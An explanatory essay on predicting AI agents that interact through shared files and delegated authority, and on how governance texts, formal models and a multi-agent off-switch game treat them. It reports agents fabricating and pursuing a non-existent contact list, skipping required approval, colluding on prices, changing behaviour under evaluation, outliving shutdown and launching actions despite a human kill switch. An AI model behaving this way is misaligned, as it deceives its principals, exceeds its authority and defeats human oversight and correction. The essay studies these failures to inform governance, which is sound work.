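# How Predictable Is One AI Agent Among Many? Shared Context, Delegated Authority and Governance

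## What it means to predict one agent among many

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool, observing the result and planning again. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and they usually test them before deploying them. These tests show how an agent behaved alone, on material the testers chose. Once deployed, the same agent may read files that other agents wrote, take over tasks from them and use permissions it received indirectly.

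How well the test result holds after that move matters for governance. Some methods, such as certifying an agent based on its test record, depend on its behaviour staying stable, while others, such as a hard cap on its spending, do not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research body Gradient Institute, funded by the Australian government, finds that interaction between agents makes attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation harder. Explaining why requires a fairly exact definition of "predictable".

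### An office with three agents

A hypothetical office has given three routine jobs to agents. A purchasing agent orders furniture and supplies, a finance agent keeps the budget and pays invoices, and a scheduling agent books rooms and delivery slots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to explain why businesses will want agents to interact. In that case, an HR agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with IT agents that set up access and finance agents that set up pay.

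All three office agents run on the same model, a trained network that takes in and produces text. Software around the model carries out the actions its output calls for and feeds the results back in. Each running copy of an agent is an instance. If the office starts a second purchasing agent in the busy weeks before a move, the two instances share a model and instructions, but they will have different text to work from because they have handled different orders. An instance's context is everything the model receives when it chooses its next action, including instructions, history, files, tool results and messages.

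The agents also share a file store, which holds a supplier list, a budget sheet and a delivery calendar. Any of them can read or change these files, so the store is shared context. Two agents that never exchange a message can still affect each other through it. Coding tools already work like this. In OpenAI's Codex, the main agent can start a sub-agent with a message that describes its job. The sub-agent keeps its own conversation but works on the same folder of files, and it reports back when it finishes (*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026). One set-up in that study asks the main agent to use up to 20 sub-agents.

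Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. The purchasing agent's principal is the office manager, who lets it place orders up to £5,000 and requires the finance manager's approval for anything larger. This permission is called delegated authority. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to collect quotations and gives it access to the supplier list, the office manager, agent and sub-agent form a delegation chain. A handoff is the point where one agent passes work or information to another.

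### What a test samples

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of an AI system, such as its performance and safety. It adds that anticipating everything the system does is often impractical or unnecessary. For the office, a useful indicator is whether the purchasing agent places an order above £5,000 without approval.

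An average score is a poor guide to such an indicator. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% over a range of roads and weather. One does worse as the road becomes more winding, so a passenger can look at the map and decide when to stay at home. Another fails in no pattern that a simple rule can capture, so the passenger can't make that decision in advance.

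A language model does not normally tie each context to one fixed action. It assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and the software draws one. In symbols:

a ~ π(a | c)

An agent draws each action a from its policy π, a probability distribution that depends on the context c. This notation follows *ReAct* (2022), an early design for agents that alternate reasoning with action. In that design, the context at step t is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t). Each action therefore stays in the context of every later one unless the software trims the history.

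To test an agent is to choose contexts and watch the draws. If the testers sample contexts from a distribution P_test, the rate of unapproved orders that they measure is an average over those contexts:

test rate = Σ P_test(c) · π(unapproved order | c), summed over all c

In deployment, contexts come from a different distribution, P_dep, so the office's rate is the same sum with P_dep in place of P_test. The two rates can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the purchasing agent skips approval 0.1% of the time when the order file stands alone, and 30% of the time when another file contains a note that looks like an approval. If 1% of the test contexts contain such a note, the testers will measure a rate of about 0.4%. If 40% of the contexts at work contain one, the office will see a rate of about 12% from the same policy π.

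This problem also arises with a single agent. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that an average score on a test set does not directly predict behaviour in any of the kinds of scenario that deployed systems meet. It cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the correlation between agents' rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the low end of that range, ranking first on one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent will rank highly on another.

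Interaction makes prediction harder, because other agents write part of c, and what they write depends on what they have read. The purchasing agent files a request, the finance agent reads it and updates the budget sheet, and by the next morning the budget sheet is part of the purchasing agent's context. P_dep therefore depends on the policies of the other two agents and on π itself, the behaviour that the testers are trying to predict, so they can't look it up beforehand as a fact about the office.

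Machine-learning theory studies a closely related problem. *Performative Prediction* (2020) examines predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining on the new data does not solve the problem, because the retrained model shifts the distribution again. The hope is to reach an equilibrium, where the model is optimal for the distribution it produces. In the office, the agents' policies take the place of θ. Testing the purchasing agent on a month of recorded real contexts would be a clear improvement. But if the testers then rewrite its instructions based on the results, the agent's new behaviour will change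 the office, and the recordings will no longer describe it accurately.

Researchers who train agents by trial and error encountered this difficulty earlier and called it non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes agents that learn at the same time, so each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected reward can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own policy and the objective environment stay the same.

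The parallel with office agents is imperfect because those learners adjust their parameters as they go, whereas the model behind an office agent normally stays fixed between releases. The office's files and notes still accumulate, and somebody may edit one agent's instructions. If the office froze all three policies, the starting files and the flow of outside requests, the system would have a definite distribution of outcomes, which testers could estimate by running the three agents together many times. Testing the purchasing agent alone would not give them that distribution. Joint testing takes many runs because, as Reid and colleagues (2026) point out, the number of possible states multiplies as agents join, and the same starting state can lead to different outcomes.

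The same report describes agents creating a context that few testers would have thought to write. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four of them searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

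### Three questions about one agent

People who call an agent predictable may mean any of three things. They may mean that it repeats itself in an identical context, which depends on the spread of π(a | c) for one fixed c. They may mean that it behaves similarly across different contexts, which depends on how π(a | c) compares with π(a | c′) for some other context c′. Or they may mean that someone can foresee which contexts it will meet, which depends on P_dep and cannot be determined from π alone.

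In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how often an agent repeats its result on the same task, which they call consistency. They run each task several times, estimate the success rate p and compute (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 whether it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Repeating a task does not exactly repeat the context, because once two runs differ in their first action, their contexts differ from then on, and a small variation can grow.

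To measure behaviour across contexts, Rabanser and colleagues rephrase the instructions, reorder fields in the data or make tools fail. They then divide the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and call the result robustness. This ratio is lenient, because an agent that solved one half of the tasks before the change and the other half after it would score a perfect 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. They use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. None of their twelve measures deals with where the contexts come from.

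An agent can behave alike across contexts and still act differently when circumstances call for it. The purchasing agent, for example, ought to stop ordering when the budget runs out. Much else in the context can legitimately vary, but the office needs one property to stay constant, that no order above £5,000 goes out without approval.

Suppose that before deployment the testers give the purchasing agent an order file for forty chairs at £6,000 and run it 500 times. It holds the order and files a request for approval every time. In its first week of deployment, it does the same with a real order for chairs and leaves the request in the file store. The finance agent reads the request, checks the furniture line and correctly records in the budget sheet that the quarter's furniture budget is approved. The scheduling agent condenses the two files into a short entry for the delivery calendar,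 "chairs approved, Thursday". The next morning the purchasing agent reads the calendar and places the order, although the finance manager has never seen it.

If the testers now reconstruct that morning's context and run it 500 times, the agent may well place the order every time. It still repeats itself perfectly within a context, but it does not behave consistently across contexts, because the price, the limit and the rule were the same in both and only a line in a calendar differed. The testers could not easily have foreseen this context, since the line appeared after two other agents shortened a request that the purchasing agent itself had written, in keeping with its rule. If the purchasing agent had emailed the finance manager instead, that calendar entry would not have existed.

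It is fair to reply that a better model might have checked the budget sheet before ordering. If an agent kept the rule in every possible context, nobody would need to foresee those contexts. Present models are some way from that; Reid and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to small changes of wording among the models' known weaknesses. A payment system that rejects any order above £5,000 without the finance manager's signature would have stopped the chair order regardless of the calendar, whereas repeating the original test another thousand times would not have.

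### How common such systems are

Agents are spreading fastest in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two organisations in ten were scaling coding agents. These figures do not show whether the agents are connected in any way.

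For their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. They had yet to see an organisation connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. In some customer-facing systems, one agent routes a query to a specialist agent, usually passing on the original context in full, and often only one agent is active at a time. This design makes contexts much easier to foresee, since testers can imitate a customer's query and a known set of documents.

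An earlier study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found the same caution. The researchers surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 92.5% served people rather than other software, and 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow its builders had laid out beforehand. Teams said they deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and professional events and finished collecting data in November 2025, so the percentages are better evidence of how careful teams worked then than of how common each practice is now.

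Coding is the exception to the rule about design, because commercial coding agents such as Codex routinely start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Agents also interact where nobody planned it. Reid and colleagues note that productivity agents acting for different people in one organisation may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and that consumers' agents are starting to use services that companies built for human customers. The office with its file store is an example of this unplanned interaction. Consultations cannot measure how common it is, and a survey that asked companies whether they run multi-agent systems would probably miss it, because these companies do not think they have built one.

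## What governance documents assume about an agent

An office that never meant to connect its agents will probably still govern each one with a test record, a list of permissions and a named person who answers for it. Much official guidance also starts with the individual agent, and its wording shows what the drafters expect to stay fixed once an agent is at work.

### Model, agent or system

The European Union's AI Act has no rules specifically for agents. Its duties apply to AI systems and to general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that these two definitions are enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has an interface. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the legislature chose a functional definition to avoid rewriting it whenever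 the technology changed.

Under the Act, regulators can designate a model as carrying systemic risk because of its autonomy or use of tools. Its provider then has risk-management duties. High-risk systems must meet further requirements for their intended use from December 2027 or August 2028. Both provisions assume that someone can describe in advance what the model or system will do. The European Commission has not settled whether three agents that share a file store are one system or three, and it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

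Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. IMDA published it in January and added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks in the May revision. Compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

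The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). A fourth text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes practical guidance on what it calls multi-agent stability, meaning resilience against failures that arise when agents interact.

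| Text | Status | What its provisions attach to | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the European Commission explains it | Binding law | Models and systems | Agents are "not a separate category" |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | The agent, for limits and identity; agents alone and in groups, for testing | "Testing agents individually and together" |
| Five Eyes guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Advice | The agent, for identity and permissions; the system, for security analysis | "each agent as a distinct principal"; component-level analysis is "insufficient" |
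| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advice | The group of agents | Test "even if agents have been individually evaluated as safe" |

In the two texts written for organisations that deploy agents, most controls apply to one agent at a time, but many warnings concern groups of agents. IMDA tells organisations to give each agent its own limits, identity and permissions. It also warns that several agents together can behave in ways that testing each one individually cannot predict. It notes, however, that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

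### What each method needs to stay the same

Testing and approval are forecasts of an agent's behavior, so they are useful to the extent that it later behaves as it did when it was examined. Permissions and spending caps limit the damage whatever the agent does. Identity and human oversight serve both purposes to some extent.

A developer who tests a model before release has to assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that the test contexts resemble those where it will be used. Both assumptions are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, concludes that pre-deployment evaluations "often fail to predict real-world behaviour". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that small changes of wording can alter the results.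 They advise evaluators to vary the conditions, including whether other agents are present. This directly tests the second assumption, but a model developer, who has never seen details such as the office's delivery calendar, can only use stand-ins for the real context.

Approving an agent only once relies on everything that testing relies on, and also on the agent's surroundings staying as they were at approval. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The approval went out of date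 because the agent's surroundings changed, even though its disposition may not have changed.

IMDA's remedy is to reopen the review when something such as the model, a tool or the business context changes, or when the agent behaves anomalously. This handles planned changes well, but it would not have caught the office's chair order in time, because the only change that morning was a new line in a shared file.

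Reid and colleagues describe a more basic problem with conventional risk assessment: the assessor approves a list of activities, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Many agent projects therefore never get past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until they can all be listed, so that approval depends much less on predicting what the agent will do.

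The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, did this for its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The company bases the agent's freedom on the consequences of a mistake, so it has less need to know how often the agent makes one.

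**Granting permissions.** If software outside the model enforces a permission, nobody has to predict whether the agent will respect it. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that prevent an agent from calling a tool to prompts that tell it not to. In another of its case studies, the data company Terminal 3 runs a payroll agent under a credential that the human resources director issues each month. The credential caps the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside its terms, whether the cause is faulty reasoning or a malicious instruction.

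Permissions do depend on how many agents hold them and when they are checked. If each of n agents can spend at most L, together they can spend at most n × L, however they behave. Twenty purchasing instances with a £5,000 limit each could commit £100,000 without any of them breaking its limit, so the office also needs a cap on the total or on the number of instances. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that if a system checks entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval after the reasons for it have lapsed.

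A limit also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do while staying within it. In another scenario from the same guidance, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow.

**Assigning identity and accountability.** The Five Eyes agencies want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", which in security means an entity with its own credentials, not the person or organisation behind the agent. IMDA asks that each agent's identity be unique and tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The link between the credential, the running instance and the answerable person must stay intact. The record will then show which instance acted, however much the agent's behaviour varies.

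Some uses of an agent's identity depend on predicting its behavior. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reputation and trust scores for agents, and a score based on past conduct is useful only if future conduct resembles it. They also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. The purchasing agent would have passed that check on the morning it ordered the chairs, because only its context had changed.

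**Human oversight.** If a person must approve every risky action, they can in principle stop a bad one, however erratic the agent is. This works only if the system recognises which actions are risky and the reviewer keeps paying attention. The Five Eyes agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is needed. A standing approval weakens this safeguard because it relies on later requests being like the earlier ones. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy partly addresses this problem. If a developer has pre-approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later command of the same pattern also writes an unexpected file, the software can ask for approval again.

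It is harder to ensure that reviewers pay attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent, since a low rate may mean that they are approving everything without checking it. But it may equally mean that the agent makes few errors. Reid and colleagues propose planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which is a better test because the right answer is known beforehand.

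All of these methods rely on assumptions, but those that limit consequences depend on things an organisation can inspect, such as a credential or a queue of requests. The Five Eyes agencies favour limiting consequences. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

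### Four practices under strain

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues look at governance from the perspective of the organisation that has to carry it out. They ask how each of four practices that most organisations already have (attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation) breaks when agents interact. They begin with the easiest setting, in which one organisation controls everything.

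Attribution means establishing which agent, and which principal, caused an outcome. It can fail because the records are incomplete, because nobody can pick out the decisive step even in complete records, or because the outcome came from a series of individually reasonable steps, none of them decisive. The chair order is close to the last case, since each of the three agents acted reasonably on what it had read. Better logs would show the sequence of steps but would not identify a single culprit. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning operational responsibility to roles in advance, so that accountability does not depend on first establishing the cause.

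Authorisation means ensuring that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. An agent that lacks a permission may ask one that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and it long predates language models. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Sub-agents can also keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. The proposed controls include narrower permissions at each handoff, a fresh check before every privileged action, and a shutdown signal that passes down the chain of agents.

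Oversight is difficult because agents produce more activity than people can review. The reasoning behind one decision may also be spread over several agents' contexts, so a reviewer can read every log and still not see how the decision came about. One suggested control is a standard form for each handoff that states the objective, the sender, the receiver and the task in terms a human can follow.

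Agents that each pass their own tests may still go wrong together, so testing them separately may not establish whether the whole system is fit for purpose. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assemble the agents as they will deploy them, starting with few agents and few possible actions, and then to inject faults such as a missing sub-agent or contradictory tool results. But they list this method among the open problems, because agents and the links between them may change after deployment, and affordable simulations are much simpler than real workplaces. By contrast, they judge that mature identity standards can already close the gaps that stop an organisation from tracing an agent to its principal. An organisation could close those gaps and still be unable to predict reliably what its agents will do together.

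### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. An agent can therefore change tiers when its owner lets it deal with somebody else's agents, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. The office is in this tier. Its managers can inspect any context, rewrite any instruction and stop the whole system. Because the agents all nominally serve the same interests, the main dangers are poor coordination and errors that spread.

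Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The office might let its purchasing agent negotiate with a supplier's sales agent on a marketplace. No participant can inspect everything, and the agents have opposing interests. Reid and colleagues give the example of two sellers' pricing agents that watch each other and stop undercutting, although nobody told them to collude. An organisation that examined only its own agent would see sensible price changes. Detecting this pattern requires data from both sellers, so the agreement must require participants to share monitoring records. It must also give someone the power to halt trading.

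In open environments there is no common authority, and an agent may know nothing about the other party. In a Sybil attack, for example, one operator poses as many independent agents that vouch for one another. Organisations can either restrict the agent to narrow goals and few tools, or let a more capable agent deal only with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established.

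The five methods work better in some of these tiers than in others. An organisation can test the whole system only if it controls all of it or has its partners' cooperation. In open settings, it cannot test its agent with agents it has never encountered. It can still limit its own agent's spending and access, which helps explain why locking down is the option available today. These limits protect the organisation from its own agent's mistakes but don't restrain other agents.

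The framework identifies who can act on each kind of failure. Reid and colleagues describe their list of failures as selective, and the framework gives no estimate of how often any of them happens.

### The case for governing agents one at a time

There are good arguments for rules that cover single agents. Organisations have to test the components anyway, because a failed system test is hard to interpret if nobody knows how each component behaves alone. Reid and colleagues call single agents the building blocks of the systems they study, and write that many, but not all, of the failures they examine spread or amplify a failure that began in one agent.

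Governance also requires someone to be accountable, and a large group is hard to hold accountable. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be responsible for each agent, its actions and its guardrails, much as a manager answers for a team. Even proposals for governing whole populations of agents rely on this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution, starts from the view that current frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks. Its first proposal is a standard ID for each agent, and others include shared tests and continuous monitoring.

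More reliable agents should also start fewer cascades. Suppose a task passes through 20 handoffs, and each independently introduces an error 2% of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If better agents cut the error rate to 0.2%, that chance falls to about 4% without any rearrangement of the system.

The calculation depends on errors being independent, and it counts only errors that somebody could recognise at a single handoff. Rabanser and colleagues note that language-model agents often share training data and fail in the same ways, so a second agent checking the first may miss the same mistake. They do not establish when interaction between agents increases errors and when it reduces them. A lower error rate also might not have prevented the chair order, because no single handoff in it contained a clear error.

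An organisation can also limit where its agents operate so that tests of individual agents stay informative. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, uses agents built into several vendors' software. Each vendor has tested its agent within its own platform, but nobody has exhaustively tested how the agents act across platforms. MSD therefore confines each agent to its vendor's platform by default, which keeps the contexts in which the agents work closer to those in which they were tested. This also prevents the agents from carrying a task from one platform to another unless MSD makes an exception.

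## Formal arguments: when safe agents make an unsafe system

MSD's rule of keeping each agent on its own vendor's platform makes sense if agents that are safe separately might be unsafe together. Before running any agents, researchers can use logic to show that this is possible.

A property is compositional if a system always has it when each of its parts does. "Cannot write to the payroll folder" is compositional, because if none of the office's three agents can write to that folder, the three together can't either. But "cannot pay an invented supplier" isn't compositional if the purchasing agent can add names to the supplier list but can't pay anyone, while the finance agent can pay any listed supplier but can't change the list. Neither can pay an invented supplier alone, but together they can if the purchasing agent adds the supplier to the list and the finance agent makes the payment.

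Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this into symbols. Let cl(A) be everything that an agent with the capabilities A can eventually reach by applying rules of the form "whoever has all of these can get that". The agent is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. Take two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden one, f, and a single rule by which u₁ and u₂ together give f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}  cl({u₂}) = {u₂}  cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

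The failure occurs because some rules require more than one precondition, and two agents can meet them together when neither could alone. If every rule had only one precondition, one of the agents could reach alone anything the pair could reach, so a pair of safe agents would also be safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

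The remedy in the same framework is to pool the agents' capabilities and compute what the pooled set can reach. This takes little computing time, and nobody has to forecast what the agents will do, because the check covers everything they could do. But the check depends on someone having listed all the rules and everything that should be forbidden.

### A hundred people and one threshold

Behaviour is harder to add up across agents than permissions are, because what one agent does can depend on how many others are already doing it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies this in crowds where each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in.

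In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two rioters. The average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

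If each person were tested alone, one person in each crowd would break a window and the other 99 would not. The crowds differ only in how one person responds to seeing exactly one rioter, and testing people alone never puts them in that situation.

This sensitivity does not require such a tidy list of thresholds. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

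r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Solving the equation for that crowd gives about four rioters if the standard deviation is 12, and all 100 if it is 13.

The model assumes that everyone sees the whole crowd, that thresholds stay fixed and that nobody leaves. Nobody has measured such a threshold for an AI agent, but Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent in a 2026 cyberattack cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue.

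### Ten agents that each fail 5% of the time

Agents can also fail together without influencing each other, if something they share causes the failure. Suppose each of ten agents fails on 5% of tasks in testing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails on a given task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten agents fail on the same tasks, so both chances are 5%. The table adds an intermediate case, where a shared cause makes every agent fail 4% of the time and the remaining failures are independent.

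| How the failures are related | At least one fails | Six or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | About 3 in a million | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Mostly from a shared cause | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every row has the same individual test results and the same average of 0.5 failures per task. Which row is worst depends on the job. If one failure is enough to cause harm, as in a chain of handoffs, correlation helps because it concentrates the failures in fewer tasks. If the office asks ten agents the same question and takes the majority answer, correlation removes most of the benefit of asking ten.

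In *Q&A*, an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), the philosopher Christian List describes a study of the majority method. A researcher marked the multiple-choice exam of an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class, and this student did much better than the real students' average. The method works when students make different mistakes, so it would not have worked if they had all revised from the same faulty notes.

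*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar agents as a separate risk. Anderson warns that one feature of a common codebase could mislead every agent that works in it, so the cause need not be shared training data. Only experiments can show how similar real agents' errors are.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much the action is worth to the human, so it has a reason to wait and let the human block the action if it is harmful. But the human may also block a good action by mistake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The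 Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether two agents that would each wait when alone still wait when they are together.

In their model, the human knows the action's true value u and approves it with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). The number β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. If the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a lone agent is corrigible exactly when

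|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

So an agent defers when it is uncertain, and stops deferring when it is confident in its own estimate or doubts the human's judgement. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) presents an earlier model in which agents also typically became more likely to ask the human as they grew less certain which game they were playing.

With two agents, both choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The agents and the human share the same true payoff, but the agents have different beliefs about it, and each knows what the other believes. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when the other agent is switched off. This corresponds to testing an agent alone. They define group corrigibility using Nash equilibria, combinations of choices where neither agent expects to gain by changing only its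 own choice. The group is corrigible if "both wait" is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait.

In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent acts by launching its campaign despite the manager's kill switch. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a variance of 1, and β is 1. Both agents are individually corrigible, but only just, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table shows each agent's expected payoff, with Agent 1's first.

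| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that both agents plan to wait. Agent 2 has no reason to change its plan, since it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching. But Agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 still prefers launching, at −0.10, to waiting, at −0.18. Both agents launching is the only equilibrium, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

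Agent 1's reasoning changes because the manager could now run only the other campaign, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Once Agent 2 has launched, Agent 1 considers the difference its own launch would make, which is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). This has a mean of about 0.38 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for deferring falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 deferred because it was uncertain, and sharing the budget has reduced that uncertainty far more than it has reduced the expected gain.

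If the values of the two campaigns added up, the difference would be u₁ + u₂ − u₂ = u₁, the same value Agent 1 faced alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then composes for any number of agents. They call this case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. The agents most at risk are those that only just pass the test alone. Adding a constant 0.15 to the joint value, for instance, makes an agent with a mean of 0.4 incorrigible, but not one with a mean of 0.2. In the advertising example, if the agents' expectations were 0.2 and −0.2, neither would gain by answering the other's launch with its own.

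The definition of group corrigibility is also strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two nations' cyber-defence agents, which each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the pair counts as incorrigible, even though agents that could coordinate would choose to wait.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

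The advertising agents fail even though they share a payoff. In other groups, the agents have different objectives or cooperate when they should compete. Hammond and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a common objective. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

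Conflict arises when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. For example, a personal assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when the two sellers' pricing agents stop undercutting each other.

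A remedy for one failure can make another worse. A message channel might have helped the drivers or the advertising agents, but it would also help sellers fix prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want.

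### Dividing up the blame

When people and agents cause harm jointly, someone still has to answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which, in some systems, no legitimate way of dividing the responsibility among individuals exists. They set four conditions for a legitimate division:

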